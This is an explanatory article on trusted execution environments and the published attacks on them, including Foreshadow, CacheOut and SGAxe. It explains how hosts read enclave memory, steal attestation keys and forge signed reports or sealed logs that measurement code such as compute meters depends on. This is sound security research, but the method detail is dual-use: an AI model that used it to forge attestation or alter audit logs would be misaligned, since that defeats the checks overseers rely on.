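# Why trusted execution environments keep failing: attacks on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV

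## What an enclave promises and how it proves it

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or change. Intel builds two kinds into its server processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD builds one, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), now in its third generation, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out machines that use it. Since 2018, researchers have broken all of these designs, most of them more than once.

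An enclave is meant to protect a program that a customer runs on a machine someone else administers. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM that sets out AMD's design, compares the customer to a tenant who does not expect the landlord to search the flat. The customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On an ordinary server, the hardware does not stop the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, from reading and changing all of their memory. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because data under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before the processor can compute on it. Some mathematical methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, a doctoral thesis from Lübeck,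 notes that their computational overhead has kept them out of general use. An enclave relies on hardware protection instead, so the customer has to trust the maker of the processor rather than the cloud company.

Most customers want an enclave to keep their data secret, but some outsiders want to know whether they can trust a reported number. Measurement code is a program whose output others rely on to judge a system, such as a compute meter, a test harness or an activity log. It often has to run on hardware owned by the party being judged. A data leak may do such a program little harm, but altered data or a forged signature can make it worthless.

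Either way, the adversary is the host, which means everything on the machine outside the enclave: the operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware and whoever controls them. The host still schedules the enclave's processor time, allocates memory and handles interrupts, and most attacks on enclaves start from one of these duties. It can also switch the enclave off, which no vendor claims to prevent.

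### Keeping the host out

Every design combines access checks with memory encryption. Inside the processor, enclave data is unencrypted, and the hardware checks attempts to access it. Main memory is on separate modules, connected to the processor by wires called the memory bus, so the processor encrypts enclave data before sending it out. Confidentiality of memory means an attacker cannot learn the data from what the modules hold. Integrity means the enclave can detect whether anyone has altered the data. Freshness means data read from memory is the latest version written.

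Intel's original SGX, from 2015, protects part of a single process. Its enclaves live in one reserved stretch of memory, where outside software reads only a fixed value and cannot write. The operating system still decides where each page goes in memory, so the processor records which enclave owns each page and at what address it belongs, and checks each use against that record. This first version's encryption gave all three properties. The processor attached a counter to every write and an authentication code to every block, then hashed the counters and codes in a tree whose root never left the chip. If someone put an old copy back, its counter no longer matched the root. The tree took up roughly a quarter of the protected memory, and Wilke gives 256 MB as the combined limit for all enclaves on a machine.

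Scalable SGX, which Intel brought to its server processors in 2021, allows 512 GB per processor socket, at the price of integrity and freshness in the encryption. Intel has since withdrawn SGX from its chips for personal computers. The newer designs all use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. On AMD's processors the formula for a 16-byte block *m* at address *p* is

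C = AES_K(m ⊕ T(p)) ⊕ T(p)

where K is the key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T(p) is a number that the processor derives from the address and from random values it draws at start-up. Nothing on the right-hand side changes from one write to the next. The access checks therefore have to carry what the encryption no longer does. Scalable SGX, for instance, stores an ownership bit next to every 64 bytes of memory. A write from inside an enclave sets the bit and any other write clears it, and if an enclave reads a block with the bit cleared, the processor shuts SGX down.

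TDX, which Intel announced in 2021 and put on sale in December 2023, protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as one enclave. Existing programs can run inside it with little change. The TDX module, a layer of trusted Intel software that runs in its own processor mode, sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor must go through this module to start the virtual machine or change its private memory map. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, and an ownership bit works much as in scalable SGX. TDX can optionally store a 28-bit authentication code with each block, which gives some integrity but no freshness.

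AMD began with virtual machines and reached a comparable design in three steps. SEV, introduced in 2016, gave each virtual machine its own memory key, managed by the AMD secure processor, a small separate processor inside the chip. The hypervisor could still read a virtual machine's registers, the processor's working storage, whenever the virtual machine paused. SEV-ES fixed this in 2017 by encrypting the registers. Both versions were designed for a hypervisor that might be buggy but not malicious. A malicious one could overwrite encrypted memory, replay old ciphertext or rearrange pages.

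SEV-SNP, the third generation, assumes a hostile hypervisor. Its principle is that if a virtual machine can read a private page at all, it must read the value it last wrote (AMD, 2020). The Reverse Map Table (RMP) enforces this with one entry for every 4 KB page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner and the address in the virtual machine where the page belongs. The processor checks the table on every write to memory and whenever a protected virtual machine accesses its own private pages.

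Suppose a virtual machine keeps data at address A, which the hypervisor has mapped to physical page X, and the virtual machine has marked that page as accepted. An attacker who controls the hypervisor now assigns another page, Y, to the same address and switches the mapping. Assigning a page always clears its "accepted" mark, so the next access to A raises an exception. The software in the virtual machine has already accepted A once, so it can treat the exception as proof of tampering and stop. This works only if the software never accepts the same address twice and the table that records these marks is sound. That table sits in ordinary memory, in a range that the hypervisor sets aside during start-up.

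| Design | Introduced | What it isolates | If the host reads enclave memory | If the host writes to it | What the memory encryption provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic SGX | 2015 | Part of a process | Fixed value | No effect | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness |
| SEV | 2016 | Virtual machine | Ciphertext | Write succeeds | Confidentiality |
| SEV-ES | 2017 | Virtual machine and its registers | Ciphertext | Write succeeds | Confidentiality |
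| SEV-SNP | 2020 | Virtual machine and its registers | Ciphertext | Processor denies the write | Confidentiality |
| Scalable SGX | 2021 | Part of a process | Fixed value | No effect | Confidentiality |
| TDX | 2021 | Virtual machine and its registers | Fixed value | Write succeeds, and the enclave's next read raises a fatal error | Confidentiality, optional integrity |

SEV-SNP still lets the host read ciphertext, because AMD reasoned that encryption already protected confidentiality. But the encryption is deterministic, so a host that keeps reading the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. Wilke describes attacks that recover cryptographic keys from these patterns alone. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* points to ciphertext hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 processors.

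### Attestation, step by step

These protections don't help a customer who can't tell whether the cloud company has switched them on. Attestation addresses this by having the processor sign a statement of which software an enclave was started with and on what platform version. On SEV-SNP, attestation works as follows.

1. The customer sends the host the software that the virtual machine should start with. It travels unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets.
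2. The hypervisor passes this image to the secure processor, which loads it page by page and hashes the contents together with the address and type of each page. The result is the launch measurement. Changing one byte, or moving one page, changes the hash.
3. The virtual machine starts and generates a fresh pair of keys, one private and one public. Over a protected channel it asks the secure processor for a report and supplies a hash of its public key for inclusion.
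4. The secure processor writes the report, which contains the launch measurement, the version numbers of the platform's firmware and the hash from the virtual machine, and signs it with the attestation key. AMD calls this the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. Each chip has its own.
5. The remote verifier fetches a certificate for that key from AMD and checks the signature. Next come the version numbers, which must be recent enough, the launch measurement, which must match the software the verifier expects, and the public key, which must match its hash in the report.
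6. If everything agrees, the verifier uses the public key to send secrets that only this virtual machine can decrypt, typically the key to its disk.

Intel lists nearly the same checks for a TDX verifier. For measurement code, the last step is reversed. The program signs its readings with the private key, so a reader who has checked the report can tie each reading to known software on a genuine chip.

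The statement covers how the enclave started. If an attacker uses a flaw in the attested program to take it over an hour later, the launch measurement stays the same.

The verifier receives only a signed string of bytes, so anyone with a copy of the attestation key can write the report on any computer, without an enclave. The forger fills in the expected launch measurement, the newest version numbers and their own public key, and every check in step 5 succeeds. One leaked key can do even more damage where verifiers accept any genuine chip, because the forged reports then pass for those of an honest machine somewhere else. The theft of an attestation key is therefore worse than the theft of one enclave's memory, since it removes the reason to trust enclaves the thief never touched. On Intel machines, SGX itself protects the key, as Intel acknowledges in a statement on memory-bus attacks, so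 a method for reading enclave memory can become a method for forging reports.

### Version numbers, TCB recovery and sealing

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. When bugs are found in it, vendors need to give verifiers a way to reject machines that lack the fix. In the first two SEV generations, the firmware reported its own version number and the signing key never changed, so an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract the key and sign reports that claimed any version.

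SEV-SNP ties the key to the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reconstruct how this works on the first processors that supported it. Each chip contains a root seed, a secret number that only its built-in start-up code should be able to read. That code hashes the seed over and over and passes on only the result. Firmware with version number *v*, between 0 and 255, receives

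S_v = H^(255−v)(S_root)

which is the root seed hashed 255 − v times. Version 10 gets the seed after 245 rounds and version 11 after 244. Anyone with the value for version 11 can hash it once more and obtain the value for version 10, but going the other way would mean inverting the hash, which nobody knows how to do. A thief who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign as new firmware. The chip repeats the procedure for each updatable layer: the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, which is its internal, patchable control program. The whole construction hangs on the root seed, since whoever reads it can compute the value for every version.

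Intel, too, issues certificates per chip and per set of version numbers. In a procedure called TCB recovery, the vendor patches a flaw, raises the version number and issues new keys, so that verifiers can refuse machines that have not been updated. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, all the parties involved have to deploy the updates. Intel publishes the new certificates and reference data, typically shortly after a flaw becomes public, and increments a counter so that a verifier can tell the latest data from older sets. Unpatched machines then get the status "out of date". Because that could cut off a large share of a service's users overnight, Intel allows grace periods. Intel no longer gives a processor a positive attestation result after its servicing ends.

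A patch can restore confidence only if it can fix the flaw and the underlying secret has not leaked. Even then, verifiers have to require the new security version number, and in practice many have not.

An enclave's memory is lost when the power goes off, so an enclave seals any data it needs to keep, encrypting it for storage on disk under a key that only that enclave on that chip can derive. In SGX, the processor computes this key from the enclave's identity and secrets in the chip's fuses, one of which Intel says it does not know. The developer chooses whether "identity" means the exact launch measurement or the signer. Using the signer lets an updated release open files sealed by its predecessor. Here, too, newer software can obtain the keys of older versions, but not the reverse. SEV-SNP gives virtual machines similar keys on request. Sealing alone does not show which of two sealed files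 is newer, so a host can pass off yesterday's copy of an activity log as current unless the enclave has some record that the host cannot tamper with.

### Three levels of host compromise

How much an attack matters depends on what the attacker must already control. The lowest level is administrator rights, which give full control of the operating system or hypervisor. An attacker may already be the administrator or may gain these rights by breaking in over the network. The next level is control of the firmware, which includes the code that starts the machine and configures its memory, as well as the management controller that lets operators run a server remotely. At this level, an attacker can install old firmware or change settings before any protection is active, without visiting the building. Shen and Qin, for example, rewrote their server's firmware through its management controller.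 The third level is physical access, which means opening the case, for example to attach a device to the voltage supply or to fit an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot to record or alter traffic.

Both vendors say they defend against administrators. AMD's white paper for SEV-SNP also treats the host's start-up firmware, drivers and plug-in devices as fully hostile. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar position for SGX, in which the attacker may control the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS (start-up firmware) but cannot get inside the processor package.

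AMD and Intel promise less protection against attackers with physical access. AMD covers the theft of memory modules from a machine that is no longer running, but excludes attacks on the memory bus while the virtual machine runs. Intel (2026) claims that its current memory protection provides confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks. Against physical attackers, it claims partial confidentiality, at most partial integrity even with the optional authentication codes, and no replay protection. Neither company changed its position after researchers carried out bus attacks on current server memory in October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the attack, repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD would not provide a mitigation.

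The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether that is fair depends on who hosts the machine. A large cloud company has guards, many customers and little reason to solder devices onto its own servers. The owner of a machine under inspection may have a reason to do so and certainly has physical access. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and notes that platform owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold.

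### How attackers get around the checks

A microarchitectural attack exploits the internal workings of a processor, such as its caches, buffers and predictors. Caches are small, fast stores that hold recently used data in 64-byte lines. Reading from the fastest cache takes 3 to 5 processor cycles and reading from main memory takes 200 to 500, so a program with a good clock can tell where the data came from. In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, then times how long that data takes to read again. If a read is slow, the enclave has pushed that data out of the cache, which reveals roughly which addresses the enclave used. Leakage through timing or other by-products of a computation is called a side channel.

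The host has a side channel that ordinary attackers lack. On SGX and SEV-SNP it can withdraw permission for a page of memory, wait for the enclave to fault on it, and so follow the program from one 4 KB page to the next. Vendors leave most of the defense to the programmer. AMD excludes such side channels from its threat model, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to researchers who spied on TDX this way, states that software inside the enclave can mitigate the problem by following Intel's guidance. The usual advice is constant-time programming, which means writing code whose execution path and memory addresses don't depend on a secret. This is feasible for a cryptographic library but not for a whole operating system.

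Transient execution leaks the data itself. To save time, a processor runs some instructions based on a predicted branch or before it has finished checking permissions, and cancels them if the prediction was wrong or the check fails. The cancelled instructions leave traces in the cache. For example, they might load a secret byte with the value 83 and then touch block 83 of 256 memory blocks that the attacker had cleared from the cache. The attacker then times a read of each block and learns the byte's value from which one is fast. Spectre attacks exploit predictions, Meltdown attacks exploit late permission checks, and a related family reads data left in the processor's internal buffers.

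In a fault injection attack, the attacker makes the processor compute wrong results. A chip needs enough voltage to finish each step in time, and if the voltage briefly drops too low, some results come out wrong. With common ciphers such as RSA and AES, a few wrong results can be enough to work out the key. Attackers once needed lasers or wires to cause faults, but modern processors let software adjust voltage and clock speed to save power, so attackers can now do it through software.

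Single-stepping makes many of these attacks more precise. The host controls the processor's timer, so it can interrupt the enclave after each instruction. It sets the timer to fire just after the enclave resumes. Interrupts take effect only between instructions, so if the interrupt arrives while the first instruction is still running, the enclave stops after exactly one. This window is very short, so the host widens it by clearing that instruction's page from the caches, which makes the instruction take much longer. Sometimes the timer fires too early and no instruction runs. On SGX, the host can detect and discard these misses by checking a bit in the memory map that the processor sets when the enclave uses a page.

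Counting steps alone can reveal a secret. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loop over the bits of a key that executes five instructions for a one and two for a zero. A host that counts the steps in each round learns the key. Researchers released a tool for counting steps on SGX in 2017, and most attacks on SGX since then have used the technique. Wilke and colleagues later extended it to SEV-SNP, and Wilke's thesis records no countermeasure for that platform.

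Intel has tried twice to stop attackers from interrupting protected code after every instruction. AEX-Notify, an optional SGX feature from 2023, runs a short routine inside the enclave after every interrupt. The routine loads the next instruction and its data into the cache, so that the instruction runs too quickly for an attacker to time an interrupt to it. Dutly and colleagues switched off the caches on that processor core and sent their interrupts from a second thread running on it. They no longer hit every instruction, but they counted instructions accurately enough to extract a signing key. On TDX, the module checks for suspiciously short runs of the virtual machine, and treats an exit as harmless if more than two instructions ran or at least 4,096 cycles passed. Wilke and colleagues slowed the processor's clock from software until a single instruction took long enough to pass this test.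 Intel has since changed the test for most configurations, but it will not fix a weaker variant of the attack that still counts instructions, and instead requires developers to write constant-time code.

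## Foreshadow: reading enclave memory through the processor cache (2018)

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) described a way for software outside an SGX enclave to read all of the enclave's memory. Unlike earlier attacks, this one did not need a weakness in the enclave's own code. The researchers used it on Intel's own enclaves, including the one that signs attestation statements.

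### Why SGX seemed immune to Meltdown

Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, lets an ordinary program read memory that belongs to the operating system, because the processor passes the forbidden data to the next instructions before it raises an error.

The same method fails against an enclave. When outside software reads enclave memory, the processor raises no error and returns a dummy value in which every bit is one. The instructions that run ahead also receive the dummy value, so they have no enclave data to leak. The International Business Times wrote in February 2018 that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure", and in March Anjuna, a company that sells SGX software, attributed this to the dummy value. Van Bulck and colleagues showed both statements in their conference talk that August. Intel had already received the first report of Foreshadow on 3 January.

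Spectre-type attacks on enclaves already existed, but they depended on certain instruction patterns in the enclave's code, which a developer could in principle find and remove.

### Getting past the dummy value

To read memory, the processor first translates the program's address into a physical address using the page table, which the operating system maintains. In a virtual machine, it translates the result again through a second table, which the hypervisor maintains. On an SGX machine, it then checks whether the physical page belongs to an enclave, and substitutes the dummy value if the reader is outside that enclave. SGX's check comes last, and the first lookup uses a table that the host can edit freely.

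Each entry in the page table has a "present" bit, which the operating system clears when, for example, it moves the page out to disk. If the bit is clear, the translation stops, which Intel calls a terminal fault, and the later steps that would substitute the dummy value never run. But the entry still contains an address, and the processor compares it with the labels on the data in its first-level (L1) cache, its fastest. If one matches, the data goes to the instructions that follow. The processor then raises the error and cancels those instructions, so officially the read has failed.

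Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues suspect in *Foreshadow-NG* (2018) that Intel's processors save time by searching the cache while they translate the address. The program's own address determines which group of cache lines to search, so the search can begin before the physical address is ready. Intel has published little about these internals, and the researchers could only infer them from experiments.

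Data in the L1 cache is unencrypted, so classic SGX's memory encryption and its tree of hashes have no effect on this attack.

### From secret to recovered byte

In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) divide the theft of one byte into three phases, plus some preparation.

1. The attacker sets aside 256 blocks of memory, one for each value a byte can have, and clears them from the cache. The blocks are 4 KB apart, because the processor tends to fetch neighboring data in advance and would otherwise blur the result.
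2. The attacker gets the enclave's data into the L1 cache.
3. The attacker marks the enclave's page as absent and reads the byte. Before the error takes effect, the next instruction receives the real byte and touches the block with that number.
4. The attacker's program catches the error and finds, by timing, the block that now loads quickly, which gives the value of the byte.

The researchers found that the secret reached the cancelled instructions only if it was already in the L1 cache, so they worked mostly on getting it there. If the host interrupts an enclave, the data it has just used is still in the cache. So are its register contents, which the processor saves to enclave memory at each interruption. Combined with single-stepping, this allows the host to read an enclave's memory and registers at any point in its execution. An attacker can also run alongside the enclave on the same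 processor core through hyper-threading, Intel's technique for running two programs on one core at once, because both programs share one L1 cache.

The host can even get the data into the cache without running the enclave. Enclave memory was scarce in classic SGX, so the operating system could move enclave pages to ordinary memory in encrypted form and load them back later. The instruction that loads a page back decrypts it and leaves all 4 KB in the L1 cache. By moving each page out and back in, the host can read the whole enclave one page at a time.

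For this reason, careful programming does not help. Constant-time code keeps an observer from inferring a key from how the program uses it, but Foreshadow reads the key itself. The attacker does not need to know what code the enclave contains.

The basic version does not require administrator rights either. An enclave sits within the address range of an ordinary program, and that program may ask the operating system to withdraw access to pages in that range, which clears the present bit. Administrator rights make the attack more reliable and are needed to load pages back without the enclave's cooperation.

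Small changes in how the attacker times the 256 blocks can decide whether the attack works. Bearshell's *Attack Overview* (2019), an independent blog post, shows a run of the public demonstration that recovered 59 of 64 secret bytes. Other runs often recovered all 64, in line with the paper. Stealing a complete cryptographic key is a harder test because one wrong bit makes the key useless, and the researchers confirmed that their stolen keys worked.

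### Keys from Intel's own enclaves

Intel implements parts of SGX in software, as enclaves that it writes and signs. The launch enclave controls which other enclaves may start. The quoting enclave holds the attestation key and signs statements with it. Specialists wrote both, nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them, and they erased sensitive data as soon as possible. For example, Intel's library puts a new key in a temporary buffer, copies it and then wipes the buffer. A host that can stop the enclave after any instruction can read the buffer before the wipe.

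The attestation key was stored on the machine's disk, sealed so that only the quoting enclave could open it. The researchers read the sealing key from the quoting enclave's memory and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They could then sign any launch measurement they chose. They signed statements that ordinary code under their control was a genuine enclave, and the Intel Attestation Service, which checked signatures for SGX customers, approved them. They also used the launch enclave's key to start enclaves that Intel had not authorized.

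Attestation is usually the first step in setting up an encrypted connection, so a host with the attestation key can impersonate the enclave to the customer, then read and alter everything that passes between the two. Van Bulck and colleagues give the example of a user who sends the private key of a cryptocurrency account to what appears to be an SGX wallet. The host could also invent the results of a computation that never took place.

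Foreshadow cannot write to enclave memory, so an attacker could not use it to change the running total inside a compute meter. The attacker could, however, change the meter's saved records by using the stolen sealing key to open the file, edit it and seal it again with a valid authentication code. The enclave cannot detect the change. Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) scored the enclave flaw at 7.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity. That score is fair for the memory of a single enclave, but it understates the harm to someone who relies on the enclave's output, because an attacker can use the stolen keys to forge both the output and the proof of where it came from.

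### Anonymous signatures and the one-key problem

The damage could spread beyond the attacked machine because of how SGX signed its statements. Intel used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each machine in a large group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures. Someone who checks a signature can tell that a member of the group made it, but not which one.

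Intel designed EPID this way for privacy. SGX came in personal computers, and if each had signed with a recognizable key, online services could have used the signatures to track a machine across services.

The same anonymity protected anyone who stole a key, because a verifier could not tell whether a statement came from an honest machine or from a program using the stolen key. Until Intel revoked that key, an attacker could use one copy to vouch for any number of fake enclaves on any number of computers. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single leaked key put the whole SGX ecosystem in doubt, and wrote that the keys they had extracted affected millions of devices.

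EPID has an optional linkable mode that limits this. It lets a verifier tell that two signatures come from the same key, though not which machine holds it. After a later theft of SGX keys, Intel said that services using this mode, which it recommends, could detect fraud, according to *New exploits plunder crypto keys and more from Intel's ultrasecure SGX* (2020). A verifier would have reason to be suspicious if one key turned up for a thousand supposedly separate customers. Linking does not expose an owner who steals the key from one machine and uses it to sign false readings for that same machine, because the pattern of signatures looks normal.

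### From January to August 2018

The team at KU Leuven in Belgium reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018. Researchers at the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and Data61, an Australian research group, found it independently and reported it on 23 January, while the first report was still confidential.

Intel traced the cause and named it L1 Terminal Fault. Its staff also found two related flaws, in which marking a page as absent defeats protections other than SGX. The researchers call these flaws Foreshadow-NG, for "next generation".

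In one of them, an ordinary program reads data belonging to the operating system or to other programs. When the system moves a page to disk, it clears the present bit and may leave anything in the rest of the entry. If the leftover bits happen to form the address of something in the L1 cache, the program can read it, although it cannot choose the address. A malicious virtual machine has more control because it maintains its own page table, so it can write any address into an entry and mark the entry absent. The processor then skips the hypervisor's table and treats the address as one in the real machine's memory. The virtual machine can therefore read whatever is in the L1 cache, including data of the hypervisor and of other customers on the same core.

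Operating systems had defended against Meltdown by removing their own memory from the page tables that programs use. This did not stop Foreshadow-NG, which can read data without a valid mapping to it.

The fixes began shipping in May, according to AppleInsider's *'Foreshadow' Intel processor attack bypasses protections for secure data held on chip*, and Intel released the corrected microcode under an earlier advisory. Intel and the researchers disclosed the flaws on 14 August. The enclave flaw affected Intel's sixth-, seventh- and eighth-generation Core processors and two families of Xeon E3 server chips. Intel's Atom processors with SGX were not vulnerable.

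### The fixes and their cost

Operating systems and hypervisors could block much of Foreshadow-NG themselves. An operating system can change the page-table entries of absent pages to point to memory that does not exist. A hypervisor can empty the L1 cache before it runs a virtual machine, and avoid running its own code on a core at the same time as an untrusted virtual machine.

Enclaves could not rely on such measures, since SGX assumes the operating system may be malicious. Intel changed the microcode so that the processor empties the L1 cache whenever an enclave finishes or the host interrupts it, and after the instructions that move enclave pages.

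Emptying the cache when an enclave exits does not protect it while it is running and another program shares its core. The researchers had already carried out the attack from the core's other thread on unpatched machines. Weisse and colleagues had not yet repeated the test with the new microcode, and could not say whether hyper-threading still left enclaves exposed. In its guidance, Intel claimed protection only against attacks from the thread the enclave itself uses.

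Intel left verifiers to decide whether to accept the remaining risk from hyper-threading, and attestation statements now record whether it is on. The processor also derives different sealing keys for the two settings, so an enclave cannot unseal data with hyper-threading on if it sealed that data with hyper-threading off. Turning hyper-threading off is not enough on its own, as Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* points out, because secrets can remain in the cache after a program stops.

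Turning off hyper-threading reduces performance. Intel advertised gains of up to 30% when it introduced the feature, and the server-testing site ServeTheHome regularly measured similar gains on its own workloads. The site's contacts called the patches' effect negligible on servers without virtual machines, but the site expected a large loss where many customers share a machine and the operator turns hyper-threading off. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security flaws, considered turning it off unnecessary against malicious virtual machines if the operator had fully updated the host and the virtual machines. eWeek's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack* reported that Amazon and Microsoft said on disclosure that they had already protected their cloud servers. Companies that ran enclaves on customers' home computers had a harder task, because they would have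 had to persuade ordinary users to change a firmware setting that slowed down the whole machine.

Intel also promised changes to the hardware, beginning with its next generation of server processors, code-named Cascade Lake.

### Did attestation recover?

Intel responded to the broken trust in SGX with TCB recovery. It raised the security version number, gave patched machines new attestation keys, and stopped accepting the old EPID group at its attestation service. Anjuna, whose earlier confidence Foreshadow had shown to be misplaced, described these steps on the day of disclosure and noted that the researchers themselves said the flaw did not undermine the design of SGX.

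New keys could restore trust after Foreshadow because the attack could not read the master secret from which the processor derives its sealing keys. Only the key-derivation hardware can reach that secret, which never enters enclave memory. A patched processor derives new sealing keys, which an attacker cannot compute from the stolen ones. The attestation key comes from Intel's provisioning service, so Intel could issue a new one to every patched machine, which then stored it under a sealing key that the attacker did not have. A flaw that exposed the master secret itself would not be recoverable in this way.

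The new keys could not undo attacks made before the patch. On their *Foreshadow* website, the researchers say that a victim would probably not be able to detect the attack, since it leaves no traces in typical logs and an administrator could alter the logs anyway. A verifier therefore could not tell which of the statements it had already accepted from vulnerable machines were forged.

Files sealed under the old keys pose a similar problem. An updated enclave can still open them, but it cannot tell whether someone altered and resealed them first. Anjuna advised customers to reseal their data after the update, which prevents anyone with a stolen old key from reading later versions. Resealing does not reveal earlier tampering, so checking a log sealed under an old key requires a second copy that the host never controlled.

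Recovery also depended on users installing the update and verifiers requiring it, which many later failed to do. Everyone's trust still rested on one secret in one enclave, so researchers could steal attestation keys again in 2020, when they found other processor buffers that leaked.

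## CacheOut, SGAxe and Skyfall: leaks that earlier patches missed (2020–2026)

After Foreshadow, Intel made its processors empty the L1 cache whenever they left an enclave. But data also passes through smaller buffers inside the processor, and in May 2019 several research groups showed that these leaked too, in attacks Intel calls microarchitectural data sampling.

### The 2019 buffer attacks

The leak that mattered most for the later attacks was in the line fill buffer. When a program asks for data that is not in the L1 cache, the processor reserves an entry in this buffer, fetches the data from a slower cache or from main memory, and passes it through the entry into the L1 cache. The processor can run other instructions while it waits. The buffer has 12 entries of 64 bytes each, and an entry keeps its old contents until something replaces them. If an attacker's program makes a read that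 is bound to fail, the processor may pass whatever an entry holds to instructions that it later cancels. The attacker then works out the value by timing accesses to memory blocks, as in Foreshadow.

In Foreshadow the attacker chooses which address to read, whereas in a sampling attack the failed read returns data left over from recent use of the buffer. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, 2020) cites the usual comparison to "drinking from the firehose". The attacker has to collect many samples, usually while the victim repeats the same operation, and then pick out the useful bytes.

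For processors already in use, Intel released microcode that overwrites the buffers with harmless data. Operating systems ran this overwrite whenever the processor switched between programs, or between a program and the operating system. Intel also began selling processors with changed hardware.

In November 2019, researchers published another way to sample the same buffers. It uses TSX, an Intel feature that lets a program group memory operations so that either all take effect or none do. If something interrupts the group, the processor cancels it, and instructions already running can pick up leftover data. Intel named this flaw TSX Asynchronous Abort. It also affected newer processors whose hardware Intel had changed to stop the May attacks. Intel's remedy was again to overwrite the buffers, or to turn TSX off.

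### CacheOut: refilling the buffer after the overwrite

Overwriting a buffer protects its old contents but not data that enters it afterwards. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to move a victim's data into the fill buffer after the overwrite.

The L1 data cache on these processors holds only 32 KB, so the processor constantly evicts old data to make room. It can simply discard data that no program has changed, because a copy exists elsewhere. It has to write changed data back to the larger second-level cache, and the researchers noticed that such data sometimes ended up in the fill buffer. The attack has four steps:

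1. The victim writes a secret, which stays in the L1 cache.
2. The processor switches to the attacker's program. On the way, the operating system overwrites the fill buffer but leaves the cache as it is.
3. The attacker loads data of its own that competes for the same place in the cache. This pushes the secret out, and the secret lands in the fill buffer that the operating system has just cleaned.
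4. The attacker starts a TSX group, makes it fail, and recovers the bytes that the cancelled instructions picked up.

If the victim only reads the secret, the processor has nothing to write back, so the attacker instead pushes the secret out of the L1 cache before the victim needs it. The victim then has to fetch it again through the fill buffer, and the attacker samples it from the core's other thread before any switch overwrites the buffer.

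This also let the attacker choose what to read. The L1 cache has 64 groups of lines, and the position of data within its 4 KB page determines which group holds it. The attacker can therefore select which 64 bytes of a page to push into the buffer by choosing which group to evict.

The researchers learned from discussions with Intel that the data travelled along an internal path between the cache and the fill buffer that Intel had never documented. Outsiders could hardly have found this gap in the 2019 fix by reading the manuals, but a paper on one of the May 2019 attacks contained an early sign of it. Researchers in Graz and Leuven also reported the leak to Intel.

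The *CacheOut* project page describes attacks on most of the processor's protection boundaries. In one demonstration, the attacker spent about 40 seconds sampling a program decrypting messages with an RSA key, then reconstructed the key in another 10. The team also recovered AES keys and the weights of a neural network across program and virtual machine boundaries, and read secret values that operating systems use to detect tampering with their memory. To demonstrate the attack on SGX, they put a picture of the Mona Lisa in an enclave and rebuilt it from the samples in real time.

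Intel called the CacheOut flaw L1D Eviction Sampling and rated its severity 6.5 out of 10, lower than Foreshadow's 7.3. AMD's processors were not vulnerable, because they had no equivalent of TSX. Cloud companies soon deployed countermeasures that protected most customers from one another. Enclaves remained more exposed, because a hostile host can leave those countermeasures out.

### SGAxe: the attestation key of a fully updated machine

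SGAxe uses CacheOut against Intel's quoting enclave. Since Foreshadow, attackers had read SGX enclave memory several times, but they had demonstrated stealing attestation keys on quoting enclaves that they built and signed themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues attacked the quoting enclave that Intel compiled, signed and shipped.

The researchers' machine ran Intel's latest microcode and the latest SGX development kit, with every published countermeasure switched on. They used a separate graphics card because Intel had issued a security advisory about SGX on machines that use the processor's built-in graphics. Intel's attestation service classed the machine as trusted. Operating systems had turned TSX off on newer processors, so the researchers used administrator rights to turn it back on, which SGX's threat model allows.

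When the researchers attacked the quoting enclave, its countermeasures already included one that Intel had added only that spring, against an attack called Load Value Injection. In that attack, the attacker plants a value in a leaky buffer, where the enclave's own cancelled instructions pick it up. The value can steer those instructions into exposing a secret. Intel responded by changing how developers build enclaves, so that the code restricts what the processor may run ahead of time.

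The researchers stole the attestation key in the same way as Foreshadow. They used CacheOut to read the quoting enclave's sealing key in the short time before Intel's library erased it, and decrypted the stored attestation key with it. They then built their own quoting enclave, which signs any statement with the stolen key, including statements about enclaves that do not exist. Intel's attestation service accepted a forged statement as genuine.

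To demonstrate this, the team set up a Twitter account that signed statements on request. Anyone who tweeted at it could pass SGX attestation without owning an SGX machine, and EPID's anonymous mode hid which machine's key had signed them.

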